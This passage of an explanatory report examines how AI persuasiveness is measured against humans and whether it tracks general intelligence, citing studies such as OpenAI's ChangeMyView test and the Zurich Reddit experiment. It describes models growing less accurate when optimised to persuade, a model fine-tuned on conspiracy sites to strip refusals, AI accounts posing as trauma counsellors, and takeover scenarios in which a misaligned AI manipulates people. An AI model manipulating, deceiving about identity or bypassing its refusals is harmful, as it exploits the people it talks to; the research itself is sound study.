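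METR also changes what it measures whenever it changes the set of tasks, as it acknowledged when it introduced a larger set in January (METR, 2026). A time horizon for software tasks is even less informative about other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which the time humans take on a task was a poor predictor of AI success at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically relevant work.

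Data from inside AI companies suggest that horizons are shorter in everyday work. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of coding agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours, while a competitor's model had reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks by March. The agents also failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

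Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. However, the projected horizons he uses are extrapolated from a different index of AI capability rather than measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. He is right that such charts overstate practical ability. METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and it found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

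### Comparison with a described group of people

A company that gives the same insurance claims to an AI system and its own staff needs a good human baseline, but not a difficulty scale or a time horizon. Many published baselines are poor. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei, Paskov and colleagues, which found baselines with small samples, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues call for more rigour and transparency and provide a reporting checklist.

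The conclusion can depend on sample size alone. Suppose five experts average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The 95% interval for the average expert is then about 55% to 85%, so a model that scores 80% may or may not be better than the average expert. With 50 experts and the same average and spread, the interval is about 67% to 73%, and the model is clearly better.

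*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, turns these concerns into specific requirements. A developer must report how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and how they performed. It must also report what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI system's. A developer without a human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

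### Choosing between the three

| | World-population level | Time horizon | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a unit | One level: B times fewer people could do the task | One hour: an hour's work for a professional new to the project | The task's own unit, such as errors or cost |
| Above the human range | No level for a task that nobody can do | No fixed maximum, but people must be able to finish the tasks | The margin can grow until the task reaches its maximum score |
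| Dependence on the human sample | Samples cover little of humanity, and language models fill the gaps | A few timed attempts per task | Complete: the result is about that group |
| Tasks without a right answer | Unsuitable unless people agree on what counts as success | The same problem | Suitable, with judges or a measured outcome |

The direct comparison is the best of the three for a decision about a particular job, because it requires the fewest assumptions, but its result can't be applied to other jobs. A time horizon is more useful for tracking progress in software over several years. World-population levels would be the most useful for comparing different abilities, but the extrapolation to humanity isn't yet accurate enough to rely on.

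Both scales become difficult to use above the human range. With a base of 10 and a world population of about 8 billion, a task that only one living person could do is at level 9.9, and anything harder has no level. Long time horizons take a lot of expert work to measure. Four attempts at each of 50 month-long tasks, at 160 working hours per attempt, would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years for one person. A theorem that no person has proved has no human completion time, so it can't be placed on the time-horizon scale.

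Tasks without a right answer are hard to measure even within the human range. In one such task from METR's November update, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results depend on human judgement and are not expressed in hours.

Persuasion is even harder to place on either scale, because success depends on the person being persuaded as well as the persuader. An argument that wins over one voter may annoy another, so the share of people who could succeed changes with the audience. Time is no better a measure, since doubling the time spent on a speech doesn't make it twice as convincing. Researchers can still compare humans and AI directly by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI persuader and measuring how far their opinions move. But they first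 have to decide whose opinions to test, what counts as a change, and how to separate the persuader's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

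## Persuasion as an ability distinct from general intelligence

Persuasion means using communication to change what someone believes, prefers or does. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) call influencing other people's beliefs one of the primary functions of language. Psychologists often study a narrower effect called attitude change. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change in how someone evaluates an object, an idea or a policy. If a voter calls a speech about a policy brilliant but keeps the same view of the policy, their attitude toward it hasn't changed, so the speech hasn't persuaded them.

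This definition covers both honest arguments and successful lies. It leaves out some things people mean when they call someone persuasive, such as charm or a large audience.

| Term | Meaning | Relation to persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, for example by deceit or pressure | One way of persuading people |
| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | Changes a belief, but perhaps not the opinion or action the persuader cares about |
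| Theory of mind | Understanding people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want | May help a persuader choose what to say |
| Relationship-building | Gaining someone's trust or affection over time | Makes later persuasion easier |
| Reach | Getting people to listen at all | Limits how many people a persuader can affect |

Influence can be manipulative even when its purpose is good. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, on using such influence for good, for instance to get people to eat better. By the definition above, a healthy-eating campaign is manipulative if it invents a health scare, but not if it accurately tells people what sugar does to their teeth.

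### Borderline cases

A persuader can succeed by telling only part of the truth. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a persuader wants another player, the target, to choose policy proposal A over B and C. In one round, the target initially prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up AI development, which the target wants, and that C makes AI less safe. But a target who knew all the facts would choose B, so the persuader has to keep quiet about B's advantages.

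Making a case while leaving things out is persuasion, and it works through reasons the target can weigh. Whether it is also deception depends on what the target infers from the omission. People expect a campaigner to leave things out and can allow for it, but they don't expect it from a doctor, or from an AI assistant they have asked for neutral advice. In those cases, the omission creates a false belief that nothing important is missing.

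Persuading someone with more facts than they have time to check is harder to classify as argument or manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to argue with facts. Conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average, which would leave about 20 seconds to check each claim. Psychologists distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people think the arguments through, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as apparent expertise. The persuader has argued well if the facts would have worked equally well on someone with time to check them, but has manipulated the listener by exploiting a mental shortcut if they worked because so many facts look like expertise. A transcript alone can't show which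 happened, but an experiment that gives some people time to check the claims could.

Finally, suppose a chatbot poses as a local nurse and makes a sound, accurate case for a vaccine. It has deceived people about who is speaking but not about the vaccine. Researchers could measure the effect of the false identity by giving the same arguments to other people under the chatbot's real identity. If opinions moved just as far, the false identity did not make the arguments more persuasive. If they moved less, part of the original effect came from trust in the false identity. The disguise may also have helped the chatbot reach people who would never have started a conversation with one.

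### Arguments about the link with intelligence

One argument that persuasive ability follows from general intelligence is that persuasion is a reasoning problem. A persuader has to work out what someone believes and wants, predict how they will react to each possible message, and plan several messages ahead. A system that plans better and has better models of people should therefore persuade better, even if nobody trained it to.

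The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* treats social manipulation as a distinct ability. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, it is one of six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, along with intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom allows that an AI might have some of these and lack others, but he argues that one skill can produce another. Persuasion may lag behind other abilities at first, but an AI that is very good at AI research could build the social skills it lacks. An AI has a superpower in Bostrom's sense only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which for persuasion would mean all the world's campaigners, advertisers and preachers together.

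The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with our relation to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but very little control over the mouse.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a trusted adviser. It does not claim that the AI could convince them of something like 1 + 1 = 3. In the post's example, the lie succeeds because six other sources have already confirmed it, all of which trace back to the same AI. Much of this influence would come from controlling what people read,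 which has more to do with reach than with skill in argument.

There are three main reasons to expect only a loose link between persuasion and intelligence. First, a persuader can move people only as far as they are willing to go, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues mention theories of communication in which persuasion has a hard psychological limit. Second, trust and reach depend on much more than intellect. A family doctor may persuade a patient more easily than a brilliant stranger does, and the stranger may never get to speak to the patient. Third, a developer can train a system specifically to persuade without making it better at anything else.

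The best evidence that two abilities are separate is that one can be changed while the other stays the same. A low correlation among similar systems is much weaker evidence, because correlations shrink when the range of ability is narrow.

### Intelligence and persuasion in people

The most direct test in humans would compare people's IQ scores with measured changes in the opinions of those they try to persuade. The closest studies measure success in sales and negotiation, or social skills that might help someone persuade others.

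A 1998 meta-analysis of salespeople by Vinchur, Schippmann, Switzer and Roth found that general cognitive ability correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but at only 0.04 with actual sales. Business Psychology, a website that summarises the research, suggests that intelligent salespeople may impress supervisors in other ways, for example by mentoring younger colleagues, whose sales then rise. Another meta-analysis, however, found a standardised effect on sales performance of 0.23 for cognitive aptitude, not far below adaptiveness (0.27) and knowledge related to selling (0.28). Sales are a rough measure of persuasion, since they also depend on the product, its price and the customers a salesperson gets.

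Research on negotiation is just as divided. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein combined many studies in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and several personality traits all helped predict outcomes. In the single experiment reported in *Sense and sensibility*, general mental ability was unrelated to the outcome of a negotiation between a recruiter and an employee. Negotiators who were better at recognising emotions achieved larger joint gains, but the individual gains went to the other party, and this suggests that reading people well is a different skill from getting them to do what you want.

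Intelligent people seem to read others somewhat better. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports this finding from a German study. Clearer Thinking, a website on psychology and decision-making, cites a meta-analysis of 471 results that found an average correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and the ability to recognise emotions in faces. At that correlation, someone at the 97.7th percentile in intelligence would be expected to be at only about the 65th percentile in recognising emotions.

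Evidence on whether more intelligent people are more charismatic is mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* reports that mental speed predicted charisma, but not skill at handling conflict or interpreting other people's feelings. In a survey of 492 people, Clearer Thinking found a correlation of −0.25 between IQ and self-rated charisma. Self-ratings are weak evidence, since intelligent people may simply be more modest. Oreg and Sverdlik's *Source personality and persuasiveness* found that persuasiveness was related to the personality traits of extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience.

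A tournament gives more direct evidence that people differ in persuasive skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 1,154 online workers compete over four rounds to change strangers' opinions. The best performers later moved opinions by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen workers. The winners had more practice and larger bonuses, so skill may not explain the whole difference. The result also doesn't show whether the winners were more intelligent than the people they beat.

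A high IQ is at most modest evidence that someone is persuasive, but the conflicting results do not show that intelligence and persuasiveness are independent.

### Scale, training and prompts

Researchers can test this distinction more directly in language models than in people, because they can change a model's size, training and instructions. A study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The attitude effect is the difference in average agreement, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

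| Change | Gain in attitude effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times more compute, identically trained models | 1.8 |
| Ten times more compute, models with their developers' own training | 0.3 (interval −1.2 to 1.9) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
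| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Scale has a substantial effect on persuasion when models differ widely in compute. The largest of the identically trained models had about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest, which is about 3.7 tenfold increases. At 1.8 points per tenfold increase, that amounts to a difference of nearly 7 points. For comparison, the commercial models in the last of the three experiments had effects of about 9 to 12 points. Models with more compute are usually better at most things, so persuasion tends to rise with general ability.

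The relationship was much weaker among the leading models. xAI trained Grok 3 with an estimated 12 times the compute of GPT-4o, but it shifted attitudes by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. There were only a few such models, and their developers had trained them in different, undisclosed ways, so the weak relationship over the range tested does not show that general ability has stopped mattering for persuasion.

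The two versions of GPT-4o are better evidence, because they were thought to be the same size and differed in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2-point gain predicted from 100 times more compute. But OpenAI's newer training may also have improved other abilities.

The researchers also trained for persuasion directly by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Across the study, this kind of training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

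The small model still wrote all the replies, so the gain shows that a system can become more persuasive without a more capable model writing them. But the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the full system included a much more capable model than its name suggests. Commercial models gained less from the method, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

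Dalmiere and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained a model in stages. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that refused fewer requests than the original. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites to overcome the remaining refusals. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally trained it on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments for the same claim. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation.

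Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy training alone. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average reader of the model trained on persuasive arguments changed their attitude more than about 62% of readers in the other group did. The paired arguments added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations). Texts by GPT-4, a far more capable model overall, changed attitudes no more than neutral text did.

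Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found the opposite, that imitation had little effect and choosing between replies helped. The two studies used different training data, and one tested conversations while the other tested texts. It is therefore unsettled which technique works best, but in both studies, training specifically for persuasion made a model more persuasive without changing its size.

Changing the prompt is the cleanest manipulation because the model stays the same. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can". Methods that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than the basic instruction. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's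 experiences and listens without judging.

Personalisation also tests the idea that understanding people better makes a persuader more effective. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on data such as age and political party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no version gained more than 1 point. This is evidence against the idea, but only for the kind of information a short survey collects. Personalisation might help much more if a model had years of information about someone.

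### Persuasion and accuracy

Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the study's conditions. Language models are well suited to persuading this way because they can produce a lot of relevant information quickly. This requires broad knowledge, which general tests measure, but much less of the planning and insight into other minds that are central to the argument from intelligence.

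It also made the models less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81% of all claims accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% accurate to 62%. Its newer training had already made it about 13 points less accurate than the older version. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 9.4 points and 16%.

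The false claims seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. An increase that small makes for a limited test, but the number of inaccurate claims also failed to predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims.

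The same model became more persuasive and less accurate when given a different instruction. A test of general ability would normally count the loss of accuracy as a decline, so this is some of the better evidence that persuasion and general intelligence are separate abilities.

### The ranking of leading models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The effects are changes in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so they are not comparable with those in the 2025 study, which are points on a 0–100 scale.

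The first experiment, in August 2025, also measured the effect of campaign advertising. On immigration, the chatbots increased support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign-style video increased it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points. The chatbots' effects were clearly larger, but the videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds. The median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, about four times what a speaker says in a minute. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation with AI can be more persuasive than a short advertisement, but it provides much less evidence about which is more persuasive per word.

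The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on people who disagreed with the position the chatbot argued for. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the 2025 study's instruction to provide facts.

| Model | Overall effect (points) | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
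| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall persuasiveness ranking doesn't match the models' results on academic tests. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, about double the score of OpenAI's o3, but it was the least persuasive of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive, was better known for programming.

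Four models are too few to show that persuasion and general ability are unrelated. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the persuasion and ability rankings would happen by chance one time in 24. Some of the gaps in persuasiveness are also small. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude led GPT-5 by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 2. Claude led Grok by 6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking is therefore good evidence that leading models differ in persuasiveness, but only weak evidence of how closely those differences follow general ability.

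The effect of the instructions is more informative. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the instruction to use facts. Its effect nearly halved, although its general ability was the same. The drop is probably not due to chance, because the effect of an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, also fell in the first experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7.

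This result also limits what we can conclude from the 2025 study. Facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive, and across all the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no significant relationship with persuasion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship, and arguing against what the person had said had the strongest negative one. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person already seems convinced.

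Claude moved opinions by 26.2 points when it argued for the two policies and by 11.8 points when it argued against them. That difference is about twice the gap between Claude and Grok. Different people heard each side, so the difference may reflect how easily each group changes its mind or how strong the arguments were, as well as Claude's skill.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made AI models substantially more politically persuasive. A similar earlier study gives this some support, since it used an older Claude model and found no significant difference between AI and campaign messages. But models released around the same time varied too much in persuasiveness for general capability to be the whole explanation.

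### Persuading without working out what someone thinks

Moore and colleagues used their game to test whether persuasion requires planning with theory of mind, which means finding out what someone knows and wants and using that to choose what to tell them. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences in one version of the game, but had to ask about or infer them in the other.

The first target was a simple program. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only if new facts made another proposal better for it. Flattery and rhetoric had no effect. Of the nine facts in each round, the persuader had to reveal two particular ones and avoid two others. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

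P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up among the remaining seven. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts, so a persuader who simply talks a lot will nearly always lose.

Human persuaders and o3 played against this program, then against people with assigned preferences, and finally against people with their own.

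| Target | Persuader | Had to find out the target's views | Could see the target's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Human | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | Human | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | Human | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

o3 did very well against the program when it could see the target's views, but no better than chance when it had to discover them. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders did and revealed about twice as many facts. The same approach worked against people. In the round with assigned preferences, when o3 couldn't see the target's views, it asked about them only 0.4 times per game and still won half its games. The researchers calculated that the same messages would have convinced the program only 2%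 of the time.

Real people are easier to persuade than the program because they volunteer what they want, may go along with the persuader when they have nothing to lose, and can change their minds about what matters. Human persuaders also benefited from this. When preferences were assigned, they won 34% of the games in which they couldn't see the target's views, using messages that would have convinced the program 2% of the time.

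The results show that a system can be good at persuasion while failing a demanding test of planning around another mind, but they don't show that o3 understood nothing about other people. Moore and colleagues accept that its failure could also have come from weak multi-step planning or working memory, or from the program's unusually unhelpful way of talking. The evidence from human targets is also limited. The 94% comes from 18 games, and o3's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the target's views were visible. By late 2026 o3 was an old model, and newer ones may pass the test it failed, but o3 would still have persuaded people without passing it.

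Better planning may still matter with more resistant people. Moore and colleagues expect human persuaders to have an advantage when the listener thinks carefully about each argument, but they have not tested this. If they are right, intelligence and persuasion would be most closely linked when the listener is hardest to fool.

### Altman's prediction

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Lee (2023) reported this remark as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

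By 2026, the order he predicted looked right, at least for written conversation. In contests run that year by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems changed more opinions than champion debaters did, although the advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. General intelligence remained uneven, as AI systems proved new theorems but also made mistakes on easy questions. This fell short of superhuman ability across virtually all tasks, and further short of Bostrom's standard for a superpower.

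The prediction was fairly safe, however, because superhuman general intelligence requires a system to be better than people at nearly everything, so almost any single ability will become superhuman first. The same prediction would have been correct about chess. It would be more informative about persuasion if AI had mastered persuasion well before other difficult abilities, but AI systems were producing new mathematics in the same year that they beat the debaters. Nobody can yet judge the "well before" part of the prediction either, because superhuman general intelligence has not arrived.

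According to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover. Accidental persuasion doesn't require superhuman skill. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even a slight, unintended bias in the answers could change more opinions than a highly skilled persuader with a small audience could.

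## How persuasive ability is measured

Researchers measure persuasion in five main ways. They ask outsiders to rate messages, compare people's opinions before and after a conversation, set up games with a hidden goal or money at stake, use AI models in place of the people being persuaded, or score debates by formal rules. These methods can rank the same models very differently.

### Ratings by outsiders

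OpenAI's human percentile for persuasion comes from a test built on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members. A member posts an opinion, such as that guests should take off their shoes by default, and gives reasons for it. Other members argue against the opinion, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

OpenAI (2024) describes the test in the system card for its model o1. The company collected posts from the forum, with "existing persuasive human responses" as the baseline, and had its models write replies. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 grades, OpenAI calculated a win rate, the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. The win rate was about 80–90% for o1 and three other models.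 OpenAI reported this as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans and put clear superhuman performance above the 95th. The *o3 mini system card* reports the same range from a repeat of the test in early 2025.

The evaluators are not the people the replies were meant to persuade. An evaluator grading an argument about shoes may have no opinion on the matter, or may have agreed with the reply from the start. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own position. It also describes an experiment in which judges chose human and AI arguments about equally often when they didn't know which was which, but slightly favored the human ones when the AI arguments were labeled. Ratings can therefore depend on who readers think wrote the text.

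OpenAI's definition counts only the pairs in which the AI's reply gets a higher grade than the human's, and on a five-point scale many pairs will tie. If human and AI replies were equally good and both received the five grades equally often, a fifth of the pairs would tie and the AI's reply would get the higher grade in only 40% of all pairs. Counting half of the ties as wins for the AI, as the usual percentile formula does, gives the correct 50%. OpenAI's description of the test does not mention ties.

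The design is still useful for quick comparisons between models because it is cheap to run and doesn't require manipulating anyone. OpenAI also shows people two political messages by different models and asks which is more persuasive. In December 2024, o1 won 47.1% of these comparisons against GPT-4o. In the o3-mini system card, o1 won 53.3%, reversing their order. The versions tested may have differed, but gaps this small are a poor basis for ranking models.

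### Win rate and rank among persuaders

A win rate of 85% means that the average AI message is at the 85th percentile of human messages. It does not mean that the AI is more persuasive than 85% of people, because good and poor writers alike post some strong arguments and some weak ones.

How far apart the two figures are depends on k, the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between writers. The rest comes from differences between messages by the same writer and from disagreement between evaluators. If all of these follow bell curves, and the AI's grades vary as much as one person's do, then

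z_rank = z_win × √[(2 − k) / k],

where z_win and z_rank are the win rate and the rank among writers, both converted to standard deviations.

| Variation due to the writer (k) | Rank of an AI with a 78% win rate | Rank of an AI with an 85% win rate | Win rate of a person at the 95th percentile of writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99th | 99.9th | 71% |
| 50% | 91st | 96th | 83% |
| 100% | 78th | 85th | 95% |

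OpenAI's test cannot show which row applies, because estimating k requires several messages from each writer. The system card still concludes that o1 "does not outperform top human writers". If k is 20%, o1 may already have outranked nearly all of them, and the mark of 95 is much stricter than it sounds, because fewer than one writer in a million would be better than an AI with a 95% win rate.

The win rate also depends on who posts on the forum and how often. Suppose 10 skilled members write 45 comments each and 90 weaker members write five each, so each group writes 450 comments. An AI that beats every comment by the weaker members and loses to every comment by the skilled ones is more persuasive than 90% of the members, but its win rate is 50%.

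The selection of comments matters just as much. OpenAI used replies it considered persuasive but did not say how it chose them. Suppose they were the best fifth of all replies. An AI that beat 85% of these and all of the others would have a win rate of 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 100%, or 97%, against the forum as a whole. The choice of baseline comments would then determine whether the AI passed the superhuman mark. Against speeches by professional campaigners, its win rate might be far lower than 85%.

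### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich used the same forum but measured whether AI replies changed the posters' own minds. From November 2024 to March 2025 they secretly posted AI-written replies from ordinary-looking accounts. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model guessed from the poster's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

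The researchers calculated the share of each kind of reply that earned a delta, then ranked that share against the individual success rates of forum members. The comparison included only members with at least 30 comments in the preceding year. The "experts" among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

| Replies | Earned a delta | Percentile among members | Percentile among experts |
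|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | | |

Unlike OpenAI's figure, these percentiles are ranks among persuaders. The summary says they approach thresholds that experts associate with existential risk. It cites the Levels of AGI, which sets Level 4 at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. That comparison is weak because frequent commenters on a debating forum are a different group from people who persuade for a living. The posters had also asked to be challenged, so they may have been easier to persuade than most people.

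The success rates may be too high because the team discarded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061 it had commented on. If nobody who deleted a post had been persuaded, and deletions were equally common in all three groups, the 18% would fall to about 8%. That is still three times the human rate, which may need a similar correction. The system also wrote 16 drafts for each post and had an AI judge pick the best, so the percentile describes the whole procedure rather than a single model.

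Some of the accounts also used false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that these included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the false identities.

The forum's moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on members without consent and broken the rule against AI-generated comments. They filed a complaint, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers apologised, decided not to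 publish the results and permanently stopped using the data. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI's test avoids these problems by using a downloaded copy of the forum.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) contrasts the Zurich result, about the 98th percentile, with OpenAI's figure of about the 78th for GPT-4o. He takes the gap as some evidence that typical experiments don't bring out all of a model's persuasive ability. That may well be true, but the gap is poor evidence for it, because if a fifth of the variation in grades comes from the writer, a 78% win rate already corresponds to the 99th percentile of writers. The two studies also used different human baselines, and most of the Zurich replies came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

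### Opinions before and after a conversation

A large 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured participants' opinions before and after a conversation and compared the results with a control group's.

Studies need a control group because ratings also change for reasons other than the conversation. Suppose the average rating moves from 30 to 42 out of 100 among people who talk with a chatbot, and from 30 to 33 in the control group. The control group may have moved because of the day's news, or because people with extreme opinions tend to give a more moderate answer the second time. The attitude effect is 42 − 33, or 9 points, rather than 12.

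Asking for opinions at the start also makes the experiment more precise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two persuaders, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the final ratings. With σ = 25 and δ = 2, that is 2,450 people per group. If initial and final opinions correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the initial ones removes 64% of the variance, and about 880 people are enough. Small experiments that find no difference between a human and an AI persuader may therefore have missed a real one.

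This design measures stated opinions, which people can change without changing what they do. Participants also know that researchers are watching them, and some may report the change they think the researchers want. The control group doesn't remove this problem, because nobody tried to persuade its members. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich team cited the artificial setting and the use of paid online workers as reasons for running an experiment on a real forum.

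The result also depends on who takes part. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) combines three experiments and finds that persuaders succeeded 3.9 percentage points more often for each standard deviation increase in participants' scores on a scale of susceptibility to persuasion. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but people with more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade in those subjects. A persuader tested on a more susceptible group can get a higher score without being any better. To compare an AI with human persuaders, researchers have to draw participants from one pool and assign them at random to the AI or to a human.

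### Games with a hidden goal or money at stake

In a game, the persuader has to get the other player to do something specific, so success is easy to score. In the policy game by Moore and colleagues, for example, the persuader has to get the target to choose a particular proposal. OpenAI uses two games in which GPT-4o is the player being persuaded.

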